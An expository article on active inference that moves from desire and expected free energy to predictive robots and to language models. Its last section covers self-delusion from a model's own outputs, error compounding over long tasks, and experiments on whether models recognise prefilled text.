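Klein illustrates the difficulty with thirst in a later paper, which Junker and colleagues summarise. To make a thirsty person drink, the prediction "when I am thirsty, I drink water" has to survive contrary evidence, such as several hours without a drink. But if the person learns that the water is contaminated, the prediction has to change at once. Ordinary updating on evidence can't produce both the persistence and the sudden change. The prediction would need an exception for contaminated water, another for salt water, and so on for every situation the person might meet. A theory that includes desires doesn't need these exceptions, because the person can just stop wanting that water.

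A person may not have to store the list of exceptions. If their model includes the fact that contaminated water causes illness, and they stubbornly expect to stay well, they could work out that they won't drink it. This makes the problem more manageable, but it requires comparing the likely results of drinking and not drinking, and the equations for moving an arm contain no such comparison.

Klein also raises a problem about experience, which he credits to Wolfgang Schwartz. Many proponents hold that what a person perceives is the brain's best current prediction. If people also move by predicting that they have reached their goal, they should hallucinate the goal first, which Klein calls absurd. The problem is smaller if the predictions that move the muscles are about things few people consciously experience, such as the length of their triceps.

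### Choosing between plans

Since 2015, Friston and colleagues have developed models that make the missing comparison. The agent predicts what it would observe under each of several courses of action, called policies, and scores each policy by its expected free energy. According to *Active inference on discrete state-spaces*, ordinary free energy measures how well a model fits past sensations, whereas expected free energy scores future actions against the agent's preferences.

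Champion, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing the Expected Free Energy*, distinguish a forecast, $F$, from a target, $T$. The forecast gives the probability of each outcome if the agent takes action $a$. The target gives high probability to the outcomes the agent prefers. One common version of the score is

$$G(a) = \underbrace{\sum_o F(o\mid a)\,\ln\frac{F(o\mid a)}{T(o)}}_{\text{risk}} \;+\; \underbrace{\sum_s F(s\mid a)\,H(s)}_{\text{ambiguity}}$$

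Here $o$ is an outcome the agent can observe and $s$ is a state of the world. Risk measures how far the forecast is from the target. $H(s)$ is the entropy of the outcomes in state $s$. It is zero if the agent knows exactly what it will observe in that state and grows as the outcome becomes less certain. The agent favours the action with the lowest total.

Suppose someone wants coffee and can go to one of two cafés, both of which sometimes run out. Each café is a state, and getting coffee or not is the outcome. The target gives coffee a probability of 0.9 and no coffee 0.1 (the numbers are invented).

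| | Corner café | Station café |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast chance of coffee | 80% | 30% |
| Risk | 0.04 | 1.03 |
| Ambiguity | 0.50 | 0.61 |
| Expected free energy | 0.54 | 1.64 |

For the corner café, the risk is $0.8\ln(0.8/0.9) + 0.2\ln(0.2/0.1)$, or about 0.04. In the usual scheme, the probability of choosing an option is proportional to $e^{-G}$, so this person is three times as likely to go to the corner café as to the station.

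The target is an odd way to write down a desire, because taken literally it describes someone who wants to go without coffee one time in ten. On risk alone, the best café would be one that ran out exactly that often. The ambiguity term corrects this. A café that always has coffee scores 0.11 in total, which is better than the 0.33 for one that has it 90% of the time.

The same score can also be written as the negative sum of two benefits: how much the agent expects to learn about the state of the world, and how well it expects the outcomes to match its preferences. In the café example, the person has nothing to learn because they know which café they are in. An agent with no preferences would go wherever it could learn most, so it would leave a dark room after exploring it.

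### What the planning models concede

Smith, Ramstead and Kiefer (2022), in *Active inference models do not contradict folk psychology*, use models of decision-making to answer the charge that active inference has no place for desire. They argue that the mathematics contains terms for what an agent desires and how strongly, although these terms are not called desires. They illustrate this with a simulated agent that leaves a dark room for different reasons, and they distinguish the drive to seek information from the drive to seek reward. In the café example, the target specifies both what is desired and how strongly. *Hierarchical Active Inference* equates the value of an outcome with the logarithm of its prior probability, so coffee is worth about 2.2 units more than no coffee, since $\ln(0.9/0.1) \approx 2.2$.

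This is a good reply to the claim that active inference can't represent desires, but it gives up the desert landscape. Smith and colleagues find desires in the models because the models keep preferences separate from forecasts, the distinction Yon and colleagues wanted to preserve. This separation also resolves the puzzle of the runner, who can forecast finishing last while aiming to finish first.

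Smith and colleagues also accept that active inference models of motor control, in which a predicted sensation moves the arm, need not contain desires. Yon and colleagues' objection about the hand and the mug concerns these models, so the reply explains how someone can want coffee but does not solve the problem of the reaching hand. That may not matter much, because once a person has decided to reach, the circuits that carry out the decision don't need a desire of their own. They do still need some way to track the hand.

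Some proponents still insist that the target is a belief. Junker and colleagues quote a 2022 textbook by Parr, Pezzulo and Friston, which describes preferences as an implicit prior belief that the agent will get what it prefers. Junker and colleagues reply that calling a distribution a "belief" in the technical sense doesn't settle what it does. They imagine an agent that prefers to see red but lives where everything is blue. It learns to expect blue everywhere but still prefers red. They consider this preference a desire because it guides the agent's choices and doesn't change when its expectations about the world do.

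In the planning models, "action is prediction" is therefore true of only part of the process. The person goes to the corner café because the outcome they forecast there is closer to what they want. The forecast alone couldn't produce this choice, since someone who disliked coffee could make the same forecast and go to the station. Once the agent has chosen a plan, it predicts that it will follow it, and at the lowest level the reflexes can still fulfil predictions of how the walk will feel.

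The two kinds of model also explain self-control differently. If action depends only on a prediction that resists contrary evidence, a dieter has to predict that they won't eat the cake. A dieter who can plan may recognise that the cake would satisfy one preference and still give more weight to a policy of eating something else.

### Competing versions of the score

Papers on planning use four formulas for expected free energy without clearly identifying one as the definition. Champion and colleagues tried to derive all four from a single starting point. The main difficulty is whether preferences concern observations, as in the café example, or the states of the world that produce them.

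- If they start from preferences over observations, they can recover all four formulas, two of them only as upper limits on the score. But nobody has given a rigorous reason for starting there.
- If they start from preferences over states, a justification exists, but they can recover only two of the four.

The derivations also assume that the forecast and the target link states to observations in the same way. Champion and colleagues give a small example in which this assumption fails. Their numbers could describe a machine whose light is green 60% of the time when it works and 40% of the time when it is broken. Suppose an agent wants to see green 80% of the time. To derive that from a preference about the machine, the agent would have to want it to be working with a probability of 200% and broken with a probability of −100%. A valid preference about the machine can only yield a preference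 for seeing green between 40% and 60% of the time.

There is nothing wrong with wanting to see green 80% of the time, since people often want more than the world can supply. The preference causes a contradiction only when it has to fit into the same system of probabilities as the agent's knowledge of how the light works. Champion and colleagues say that preferences are not part of the generative model, although some earlier papers equated the two. Their example gives a mathematical reason for keeping them separate.

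People can still build working agents despite this problem. Champion and colleagues note that existing programs plan well with preferences of either kind, and that trouble comes from using both kinds together or treating the formulas as interchangeable. All the formulas agree in the special case where each state always produces its own distinct observation. Friston and colleagues derived this agreement from the free energy principle for systems with almost no random disturbance, but most decisions involve more uncertainty than that.

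Champion and colleagues leave open whether agents that use different formulas would behave differently, but in an extreme case they clearly would. Suppose a parent can choose between a careful babysitter and a careless one, who will both send the same message that the child is fine. The two options score the same if the parent's preferences are only about messages, but the careful babysitter scores better if they are about the child. Most parents would say they care about the child, which favours preferences over states. However, preferences over observations are often easier to specify, because an agent needs a fairly complete model of the world before it can have preferences about hidden states.

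### Where the preferences come from

None of these formulas determines what an agent prefers. In the café example, the 0.9 for coffee was given. Researchers sometimes supply the goal less openly. Junker and colleagues describe a 2009 simulation in which researchers first showed the agent the correct sequence of actions while it could not intervene. When they then let it act, it reproduced what it had learned to expect. The agent needed no reward signal because the researchers had already chosen what it would see.

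Sajid and colleagues (2021) tried to make an agent learn its preferences by the same kind of updating it used for its beliefs. The agent came to prefer the outcomes it observed more often. Junker and colleagues compare this to a visitor to an Italian village who orders at random, happens to have spaghetti slightly more often than other dishes, and concludes that spaghetti is their favourite. In the simulations, an agent that met obstacles more often than its goal learned to seek out the obstacles. People, by contrast, can dislike a dish after one bite, no matter how often they expect to be served it.

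Junker and colleagues see a dilemma here. If preferences change with the same evidence as beliefs, the two will converge, and the agent will end up wanting whatever usually happens. If preferences change by their own rule, the theory needs a separate account of value, as in reinforcement learning, where an agent learns from rewards. *Born to act* (Krupnik, 2025) rejects the choice between belief and desire and treats desire as a hierarchy of inferences, from the agent's changing emotional state down to the precision of particular policies. That might explain why a desire's strength varies from day to day, but it explains the desire itself only if the emotions don't already depend on what the agent wants.

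The free energy principle offers a more general answer. A living thing has to stay within certain limits to survive, so it will behave as if it expects to stay within them. This gives some reason why animals should prefer a body temperature near 37°C, but not why someone should prefer coffee or want to win a race. Klein adds that evolution favours organisms that both survive and reproduce, and that the principle explains little about reproduction.

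Active inference takes goals as given, as many other approaches do. Reinforcement learning usually starts from a reward that someone has specified, and economists usually start from people's preferences. The assumption is a problem mainly for the claim that prediction can replace goals altogether.

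## Robots that act by making predicted sensations come true

Robots built on active inference show what it takes for a predicted sensation to move a body, because an engineer has to supply the goals and every precision and gain that the theory leaves open. Other engineers, mostly working outside the theory, have built robots that predict a video of a task and then make the movements that would produce it.

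### Reaching with the theory's equations

In *Active inference body perception and action for humanoid robots*, Oliver, Lanillos and Cheng (2019) ran the equations of perception and action on the iCub, a child-sized humanoid. Their program estimates four joint angles, three in the arm and one in the torso, and uses them to predict what the joint sensors should read and where the hand should appear in the camera images. It uses errors in either prediction to revise the estimate and to change how fast the joints turn.

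The goal is an object in view. The program predicts that the hand is moving towards the object, so its estimates of the joint angles are ahead of the real angles, and the joints turn to reduce the difference. When the hand reaches the object, the predicted motion falls to zero and the arm stops.

Oliver and colleagues tuned the variance of each signal by hand, as well as a separate gain for action, and normally kept them constant. The robot therefore starts to move without any sensory attenuation. A version of the equations with one joint and no vision suggests why. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the joint is at 0, the target is at 10, and the expected speed equals the remaining distance. If the joint sensor has precision $\pi$, the estimate settles at $10/(1+\pi)$ before the joint moves. The joint then accelerates in proportion to the error multiplied by its precision:

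| Precision of the joint sensor | Estimated position before the joint moves | Weighted error driving the joint |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 8 | 2 |
| 4 | 2 | 8 |
| 100 | 0.1 | 9.9 |

A precise sensor leaves little prediction error, but its precision multiplies that error, so the joint accelerates more. Unlike the arm on a spring, the iCub doesn't stall, because its motors have their own controllers, which supply whatever force a given speed requires. Whether a predicting machine needs sensory attenuation seems to depend on the mechanism that turns its predictions into movement.

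The robot failed to reach all its targets when it used only its joint sensors, because its model of the arm didn't quite match the real arm. It reached them by roundabout paths when it used only vision, and did best when it used both. Random noise in the joint sensors with a standard deviation of 10 degrees made little difference, but 40 degrees made the arm oscillate. The robot couldn't do the task when the noise was high and the program still treated the joint sensors as precise.

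Oliver and colleagues also had the robot reach for the eight corners of an imaginary box. The mean error was 0.67 cm, compared with 1.69 cm for the iCub's standard inverse kinematics program, which calculates the joint angles that should put the hand in a given place. The standard program didn't use the cameras to correct the hand's position, so much of the difference probably comes from visual feedback, which a conventional controller could also use. The active inference program still has to solve an inverse problem. To turn the direction of the object into expected joint motion, it inverts the relation between joint speeds and hand speed with the pseudoinverse, a standard tool in robotics.

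Researchers have since applied the approach to longer tasks. *Mobile Manipulation with Active Inference for Long-Horizon Rearrangement Tasks* (Pezzato, Çatal and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that combines a similar whole-body controller with a higher level that chooses between skills. The system outperformed the leading alternatives on three long tasks in Habitat, a simulated benchmark for mobile robots.

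### A robot in front of a mirror

Robots were using one model both to make and to recognise movements before the iCub experiments. Clark describes work from the 2000s by Jun Tani and colleagues, whose recurrent neural networks learned to predict a robot's sensations. A few adjustable values determined which movement the network predicted. Setting these values produced a movement, and to recognise someone else's movement, the robot adjusted them until the predictions matched it. The networks divided continuous movement into reusable pieces, which the robots used for imitation.

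In *Robot self/other distinction*, Lanillos, Pages and Cheng (2020) added a test of whether the robot was producing the movement it saw. Their robot, TIAGo, waved its arm left and right at irregular intervals in front of a mirror. At first it couldn't predict where the reflected hand would appear, so it spent about ten seconds learning how its joint angles related to the moving shape in the image. A second network checked whether the motion in the image fitted the robot's current action. As long as the predictions held, the program accumulated evidence that the movement was the robot's own.

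The robot identified its reflection as itself in all 100 trials, ten in each of ten positions. It also correctly distinguished itself from a second TIAGo robot that made the same movements with different delays, and from a person who tried to copy it. It did not use appearance, so it would have mistaken a perfectly synchronised partner for itself.

Like the Bielefeld model that wrote digits, the robot uses vision to judge who is moving, and it does so only while it is moving too. A spectator sitting still has no movement of their own to compare with what they see.

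Lanillos and colleagues also observed that the other agent's hand sometimes drew the robot into movements resembling imitation, which is the spectator's problem in a real machine. Their algorithm suggests an explanation, though they don't state it. It treats any moving shape the camera detects as evidence about the robot's own hand, so another agent's hand shifts the estimated joint angles, and the joints move to match. The program calculates the probability that the robot is seeing itself, but doesn't use it to reduce the weight of the visual error. Doing so might reduce the copying, but only after the robot had identified whose hand it was seeing.

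### Acting out a forecast video

The second group of robots grew out of programs that generate video. In 2023 Yilun Du and colleagues built UniPi, which generated a video of a task from a written instruction and then used a program called an inverse dynamics model to work out the actions that would lead from each frame to the next. *From World Models to World Action Models* (2026) uses the name "world action model" for systems that couple a visual forecast with actions in this way. It also includes several looser arrangements, such as Video Prediction Policy, which takes its actions from the internal features of a video model without needing a finished video.

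*IRIS* (2026) points out that a robot with the two-stage design succeeds only if its inverse dynamics model can turn the predicted visual changes into accurate actions, and that developers usually train this model on a small set of demonstrations of particular tasks.

DreamZero, which Ye, Ge and colleagues (2026) present in *World Action Models are Zero-shot Policies*, uses one network for both stages. It is a video generator with 14 billion parameters, which the researchers, at the chipmaker NVIDIA, trained further on about 500 hours of people operating a two-armed robot by remote control. It works as follows:

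1. The network receives recent camera images, a written instruction and the robot's current joint positions.
2. It starts with random noise in place of the next 1.6 seconds of video and the 48 joint targets that go with it. Over several passes it removes the noise from both together, which leaves a video and a matching list of targets.
3. The robot's controller carries out the targets at 30 per second while the network prepares the next set.
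4. Real camera images replace the forecast ones in the network's memory, so errors in the forecast don't build up.

The first version took 5.7 seconds to produce each set, too slow to control a robot. Faster hardware and software cut this to 0.15 seconds.

Ye and colleagues compared DreamZero with vision-language-action models, which go directly from images and an instruction to movements. They tested all the robots in new places with new objects and gave partial credit for unfinished tasks. On familiar kinds of task, DreamZero averaged 62.2% and the best rival averaged 27.4%. On ten tasks absent from its training, such as ironing and untying shoelaces, DreamZero averaged 39.5%, compared with 16.3%. Complete success was rarer in a separate test on a one-armed robot, where DreamZero finished 9 of 40 attempts at unfamiliar tasks and two rivals finished 5 and 3.

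Most failures began with a mistake in the predicted video, which the robot then carried out. When the task was to pick up a marker and draw a line on a whiteboard, DreamZero predicted a robot passing the marker from one hand to the other, and the real robot did the same. Another robot had to open an oven, but the predicted video showed it picking up the bread first. The robot did so and got stuck at the closed oven.

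### Whether the forecast causes the movement

These mistakes resemble James's ideo-motor action, in which the idea of a movement produces the movement, but the video may not be causing the robot's movements. DreamZero generates the video and the joint targets together, so a misunderstood instruction could make both wrong.

In *Fast-WAM*, Yuan, Dong and colleagues (2026) built four versions of one system to test the role of the forecast. Three learned to forecast video during training, but only two of those generated a forecast when they acted. The table gives success rates on two simulated benchmarks.

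| Version | RoboTwin | LIBERO |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasts video first, then chooses actions | 91.3% | 98.0% |
| Generates video and actions together | 90.6% | 98.5% |
| Learned to forecast, but acts without a forecast | 91.8% | 97.6% |
| Never learned to forecast | 83.8% | 93.5% |

Skipping the forecast when choosing actions barely affected success rates, but removing it from training lowered them. In towel folding with a real robot, the version never trained to forecast succeeded only 10% of the time. The version that forecast video before acting had the highest success rate of the four, but took 0.81 seconds to choose its actions, compared with 0.19 seconds for the version that skipped the forecast.

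Results from a faster version of DreamZero support the same conclusion. Ye and colleagues trained it to choose clear actions while the video was still mostly noise. It scored 74% at clearing a table, compared with 83% for the slower version, and the margins of error overlapped.

In active inference, a movement can't start without a prediction of how it will feel. These robots can act without predicting what they will see, so they don't fully share the theory's mechanism. In both cases, though, it is useful to learn to predict before learning to act.

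### Forecasts, decoders and reflexes

A robot's servo loops resemble a reflex arc more closely than its inverse dynamics model does, although that model also turns a prediction into action. Zhang and Deng (2026), in *Neuro Inspired Robotics*, explain that nearly all learned robot controllers output positions. Separate servo loops compare each target position with the real one, up to 1,000 times a second, and turn the difference into force. Active inference says the spinal cord does something close to this. The inverse dynamics model acts earlier, working out which joint positions would make the forecast scene come true. The theory assigns that job to the generative model.

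| | Active inference | iCub | DreamZero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main prediction | How the body will feel | Joint angles and the hand's visible position | A video of the task |
| Source of joint positions or speeds | Generative model | Expected motion towards the object | The network that generates the video |
| Source of force | Reflex arcs | Motor controllers | Servo loops |
| Weight of sensory errors | Changes with the situation | Set by hand | No explicit setting |

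Zhang and Deng emphasise that robots command positions, whereas the nervous system's final command specifies effort. They are describing the output of the spinal motor neurons. According to active inference, the signal the brain sends to those neurons does specify positions.

DreamZero's timing has an effect analogous to sensory attenuation, although the robot has no mechanism that lowers the weight of its senses so that it can start moving. Once it has a set of targets, new camera images can't cancel them until the network produces another set. Zhang and Deng note that many robots carry out half a second to two seconds of movement from a single observation. During that time, evidence that the arm hasn't moved doesn't affect the plan. If someone knocks the arm, only the servo loops respond, and they push back whether or not they should, a drawback also familiar from the theory.

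The training data may also help, because Ye and colleagues removed the periods when the robot was idle. A network trained on many such periods might predict that a still robot will stay still, which would resemble the problem of the person who can't start reaching for a cup. This is an interpretation of a routine data-preparation step, and nobody has shown that DreamZero would freeze without that step.

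A system called Unified World Models offers a closer parallel to precision. According to *World Models for Embodied Intelligence* (2026), it has separate noise settings for video and actions, so the same network can generate actions, predict their results, infer the actions behind a video or just generate video. A signal that is all noise carries no information, like one with zero precision, and a signal without noise is treated as known. Changing the settings therefore changes the network's task, much as changing precision is supposed to switch the brain between acting and observing, although in the robot the user chooses the task.

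Some newer designs make more use of prediction errors while the robot is acting. *PredVLA* (2026) uses differences between predicted and observed sensations to revise an internal state, which then determines the action. *PREM* (2026) keeps each forecast until the corresponding observation arrives, then uses it to regulate what the robot's memory stores. Both resemble the theory's account of perception more than its account of reflexes.

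### Forecasting a person's movement

A robot that shares a table with someone has to forecast that person's movements as well as its own. DreamZero probably carries out only its own because the joint targets it learned from belonged to the robot's arms. When Ye and colleagues added 12 minutes of video of people doing nine unfamiliar tasks, the network learned only to forecast the video, which had no actions attached. The robot's average score on those tasks rose from 38.3% to 54.3%, though with wide margins of error. *From Egocentric Human Video to Robot Manipulation* (2026) describes other systems that also learn to forecast from human video and to act from robot data.

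The network can therefore forecast a person's arm moving while the robot's arm stays still. This resembles the generative model suggested earlier for human spectators, which represents who is moving and needs no change in precision. The network also outputs joint targets separately, so an operator can generate a forecast without sending commands to the motors. Standard motor control theory explains imagined movement in much the same way.

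A robot can use the same forecast of human movement to anticipate what a person will do or to guide its own movement. *Seeing Space and Motion* (2025) describes how Gen2Act generates videos of people doing a task to guide a robot. Ye and colleagues also expect robots with more human-like bodies to learn more from human video. Such robots might be worse at distinguishing a person's hand from their own, particularly if it appears where the robot's hand usually does.

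DreamZero has shaken hands with people, scoring 59.2%, but a handshake is a poor test of copying because both hands should move up and down together. A better test would be to tell the robot to keep still while someone beside it reaches for a cup, and record whether its joint targets change. If they did, softer servo loops would reduce the copying, as lower reflex gain is supposed to do in a spectator. In most robots the learned controller can't adjust the stiffness of these loops. Zhang and Deng propose letting it do so, though their aim is to handle objects more gently.

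## Language models whose outputs are their predictions

DreamZero predicts a video of a task, but servo loops still have to move its arm. A language model needs no such machinery, because its prediction of the next piece of text becomes that piece once software picks one of the possibilities. Few systems act by predicting so literally, so some researchers have asked whether active inference also describes language models.

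### From a probability to a sentence

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. In pretraining, the first stage of training, developers show a neural network a huge amount of human writing. The network gives a probability to every possible next token, and training adjusts it to make the actual next token more probable. The penalty is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the network gave to the actual token. This is the same measure of surprise for which free energy is an upper bound. The penalty is 0.69 for a token given a probability of 50%, and 4.6 for one given 1%.

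The trained network writes in a loop:

1. It reads the text so far and computes a probability for each possible next token. After "The cup is on the", it might give "table" 60%, "shelf" 25% and everything else 15% (the numbers are invented).
2. The software that runs the network draws one token at random according to these probabilities.
3. The software adds that token to the text, and the network reads the longer text and computes the next set of probabilities.

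If the software samples "shelf", every later prediction is based on a text in which the cup is on the shelf. In pretraining, by contrast, the next token comes from a human author whatever the network predicted. Asvin G. and Lindsey (2026) point out in *From Simulation to Enaction* that pretraining therefore gives a network no incentive to model the consequences of its own outputs.

### Whether this is active inference

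Kulveit, von Stengel and Leventov (2023), in *Predictive Minds*, call language models atypical active inference agents. Like the brain in the theory, a language model has a generative model that it acquired by reducing prediction error. It also acts, since each token it sends to a user is a "micro-action" with some effect on the world. They don't think it needs a tangible body, because it still interacts physically with its surroundings. The main difference they see is that an animal constantly senses the results of its actions, whereas in 2023 the results of a model's outputs could reach it mainly through the training of a later model.

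Kulveit and colleagues also use the theory to explain why language models state falsehoods as fact. A person perceives the world from one place at one time, whereas a language model's training resembles overhearing conversations that switch every few minutes to other speakers in other years. Someone who overhears "Heretics must die!" this way could be listening to a history lesson, a fantasy tale or a video game, and a system that learned this way will sometimes continue the wrong one. They add that the model's output becomes part of its input, with nothing to distinguish the two. They compare this to the delusion that someone else controls one's movements, which Brown and colleagues had linked to a failure of sensory attenuation.

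Pezzulo, Parr, Clark, Friston and colleagues (2025) take the opposite view in *Generating meaning*. They argue that a living thing's survival depends on its generative model capturing and controlling the sensory consequences of action. Action constantly tests the model, and they think genuine understanding requires such tests, which a model that learned passively from text has never had. In reply to an early version of this argument, Kulveit and colleagues said that the difference was one of degree and might mostly disappear as the feedback became faster.

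Feedback within a single task has become much faster. Language models now write a program, run it, read the error message and try again. Developers also train them by reinforcement learning on the results of their own attempts. This answers part of the objection, because running a program can now show that the model's prediction about it was wrong. It doesn't answer the part about survival, since nothing a coding model does keeps it alive. *Active Inference for Physical AI Agents* (2026) distinguishes physical agents from "offline" AI by their closed loop of perception and action. A coding model has a closed loop but no body, so it fits neither category.

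Some of the disagreement is about what "active inference" means. *The two conceptions of Active Inference* distinguishes active inference as a theory of agency, which could apply to almost anything that acts, from active inference as a design for an intelligent system. Language models fit the first more easily than the second. *Active Inference in Discrete State Spaces from First Principles* (2025), for example, compares an agent's predictions of its sensations to a language model's predictions of text. But the agent in that paper also compares possible actions by their expected free energy, which a language model doesn't do when it draws the next token. Researchers have started applying the theory to AI agents directly, as in *Active Inference as Context Acquisition for AI Agents* (2026).

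### A choice that looks like evidence

Feeding a model its own output causes a problem whether or not the model has a body. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch et al., 2021) explains the problem with an example of two boxes, one holding a prize and the other a frog. An expert who knows where the prize is always opens the right box. An imitator learns by watching many rounds, but never knows in advance where the prize is.

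As a spectator, the imitator predicts well. Before the expert moves, each box has a 50% chance of holding the prize. Once the expert opens box 1, Bayes' rule gives

$$P(\text{prize in 1} \mid \text{expert opens 1}) = \frac{1 \times 0.5}{(1 \times 0.5) + (0 \times 0.5)} = 1$$

Now the imitator has to play. It gives each box a 50% chance of being the expert's choice, so it picks one at random, say box 1. If it then updates on its own choice as it did on the expert's, its confidence that the prize is in box 1 rises from 50% to 100%. Had it picked box 2, it would have become just as certain of that box. Ortega and colleagues call this a self-delusion.

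The imitator's choice didn't depend on where the prize was, so it would have picked box 1 half the time in either case:

$$P(\text{prize in 1} \mid \text{imitator opens 1}) = \frac{0.5 \times 0.5}{(0.5 \times 0.5) + (0.5 \times 0.5)} = 0.5$$

In causal inference terms, the imitator has to treat its choice as an intervention, so it can learn from what it finds in the box but not from the fact that it opened the box.

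With two boxes the delusion ends as soon as the frog appears. It can last much longer when the results are noisy. Ortega and colleagues simulated a gambling machine with five arms. The best arm pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. The expert pulls the best arm 60% of the time and each of the others 10%. Suppose an imitator that starts with no idea which arm is best pulls arm 3. Their numbers give the following confidence that arm 3 is the best one:

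| How the imitator treats its own choice | Before the pull | If arm 3 pays | If arm 3 pays nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| As if the expert had made it | 20% | 82% | 33% |
| As its own intervention | 20% | 43% | 8% |

The deluded imitator becomes more confident that arm 3 is the best even when a pull loses. The loss divides the odds that arm 3 is the best, relative to any other arm, by three, but the imitator treats its own pull as an expert's choice, which multiplies them by six. Each losing pull therefore doubles the odds. In three simulated games of 20 pulls, deluded imitators got stuck on a wrong arm twice, while imitators that treated their choices as interventions settled on the best arm all three times.

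In a language model, the hidden fact is whatever a human writer knew but didn't put into the text. Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models*, imagine a model that has to discuss a research paper without knowing who wrote it. The model guesses "Maxwell". The text then includes the claim that Maxwell wrote the paper, and people who write such claims usually know, so the model goes on to treat Maxwell as the author. The problem is small if the text already reveals the fact, because the guess then adds no information.

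Ortega and colleagues note that the brain may avoid this error with an efference copy. Active inference has no efference copy, so its generative model has to represent in some other way that a movement was one's own. Brown and colleagues' simulated person did this with separate internal and external causes.

### Two remedies

Ortega and colleagues propose to remove the delusion in training, using a method they call counterfactual teaching. The imitator makes its own choice, which becomes part of the history, and the expert then reveals what they would have done. Training makes the expert's choice more probable in that situation, without treating the imitator's choice as the expert's. In the box game, when the imitator opened box 1, the expert would point to box 1 in half the rounds and to box 2 in the other half, so the imitator would learn that its own choice doesn't indicate where the prize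 is.

This requires an expert who knows the hidden fact and is present while the imitator plays, so recordings are not enough. If the imitator opens box 1 but the recorded expert opened box 2, the recording doesn't show what would have happened after box 1. A different recording that begins with box 1 comes from a round in which the prize was somewhere else. More recordings don't help because they all have the same flaw, and Ortega and colleagues leave learning from recordings alone as an open problem.

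Conversation adds another difficulty because either party might write any given token. The model would have to learn what follows each token both when a person wrote it and when the model did. For three tokens with two possible values each, distinguishing who wrote each one raises the number of possible histories from 8 to 64.

Douglas and colleagues studied a simpler remedy, training the model further on its own attempts and their real results. They built a padlock with 15 switches. Ten had the same correct setting in every game, and the last five changed at random. The model learned from experts who knew the whole code, so it learned to predict that the lock would open after anyone had set those five. When the model played, it guessed the last five settings but still predicted success. Further training on its own games reduced the researchers' measure of this delusion from 1.39 to 0.18,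 where zero means no delusion.

The extra training largely stopped the model from predicting success after a guess, but the model still found the right code in only 17.1% of cases, compared with 16.3% before the training.

The same paper describes a related error, in which a model's output rests on a wrong prediction of its own later choices. In a card game, a player chooses a diamond or a heart three times. Three diamonds always win, a heart on the first turn wins half the time, and anything else loses. Among players who choose at random, two thirds of the winners started with a heart. A model that learned from these players and then had to produce a winning game would also usually start with a heart. Its first choice would reflect how random players continue after a diamond, even though the model itself would choose two more diamonds and win every time. If it repeatedly learns from its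 own winning games, the share that start with a diamond rises from a third to a half, then two thirds, then four fifths.

Douglas and colleagues proved that, under fairly strict assumptions, such retraining leads to the best strategy in the limit. They argue that a larger model or more recordings would not fix either error, because the model already predicts its training data correctly. Their experiments used only small networks and simple games. Training chatbots on their own outputs is now routine and could have the same effect, but it also changes so much else that the effect is hard to isolate.

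### Errors that breed errors

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, measured how reading their own mistakes affects language models. They gave each model a list that paired common five-letter words with numbers from −99 to 99. On each turn, the model received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. All but the smallest models were nearly perfect on the first turn, but within 15 turns even the best model tested, Qwen3-32B, had made a mistake in more than half of its runs.

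A small constant error rate can't explain this. If a model gets each step right with probability $p$, it gets $H$ steps in a row right with probability $p^H$, so its chance of a perfect run falls to a half at

$$H = \frac{\ln 0.5}{\ln p}$$

With $p$ at 99%, that is about 69 steps. Falling to a half by step 15 would take a constant accuracy of about 95% per step. The model's accuracy started well above that, so it must have dropped along the way.

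To find out why, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the models' earlier answers so that a chosen share of them were wrong, then measured accuracy at turn 100. They scored only whether the model added the new number correctly to its previous total, so an old mistake didn't automatically count again. When the history had no errors, very large models were still almost perfect. The more errors it contained, the less accurate the models became, whatever their size. Similar problems appeared in more realistic tests, such as online shopping tasks.

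The likely reason is that these models learned to continue texts, and a text full of wrong sums usually goes on to contain more of them. The imitator's choice in the two-box case was worthless as evidence, but a model that has really made several mistakes has some reason to predict another. However, its prediction also produces the next answer, so predicting a mistake makes one more likely.

Models that write out their reasoning before they answer, which developers train by reinforcement learning, did not have this problem. At turn 100, Qwen3 models in this mode were as accurate after a history of only wrong answers as after a history of correct ones. Sinha and colleagues suggest two explanations. Reinforcement learning rewards success at the task, which may weaken the tendency to continue a text in the same way. The models' earlier reasoning is also deleted between turns, and the new reasoning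 didn't refer to earlier answers. Deleting the history helped ordinary models too, which gives the second explanation some support. Telling ordinary models to check their work did not completely fix the problem.

Reasoning also let models complete far more steps in one turn. The largest models couldn't reliably add more than about six numbers when they had to answer immediately. GPT-5, the best reasoning model in the 2025 tests, managed 2,176.

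### Words the model did not choose

Mistakes in the rewritten histories affected ordinary models as if the models had made them. A model might resist such rewriting if it could distinguish its own words from a prefill, which is text that someone else has placed in its turn.

Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, tested this on Anthropic's language models, mainly Claude Opus 4.1. He showed the model a sentence and asked which word came to mind, then forced its answer to be an unrelated word, such as "bread". When asked whether it had meant to say that, the model usually answered that the word was an accident.

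The model could have worked this out from the text alone, since "bread" was an unlikely answer. To test whether it also used a record of what it had been about to say, Lindsey added the internal activity pattern for "bread" while the model processed the sentence. Across 50 sentence-word pairs, this made the model significantly less likely to call the forced word an accident, and it sometimes made up a reason for having thought of bread. Adding another word's pattern, or adding the right pattern after the forced word, didn't have this effect. The model's answer therefore depended partly on its internal state before the word appeared.

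The ability is unreliable. In a related test, the model had to report whether Lindsey had inserted a concept into its activity and name the concept. It succeeded only about 20% of the time under the best conditions. Models that had only been pretrained did no better than chance.

Asvin G. and Lindsey found a similar check in Llama 3.1 70B, an openly available model. For example, they asked it to think of a food and prefilled its answer with "Haggis is". The model then usually reported, correctly, that someone else had written the opening. Next they replaced the network's stored record of the question with that of a request to describe haggis, leaving the answer unchanged. In four of five topics, the probability of reporting a prefill fell below 1%. The swap worked even after the model had finished answering, so the model seems to compare the answer with its earlier plan only when it reports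 on the answer.

Models also respond differently to their own writing when they aren't asked whether they wrote it. Asvin G. and Lindsey gave five models their own and one another's answers to the same 20 questions. Each model was most certain about the next token when the text was its own. The pretrained version of Llama did not show this greater certainty for text that its chatbot version had written. Asvin G. and Lindsey call the effect recognition, but a model may find its own style familiar without representing who wrote the text.

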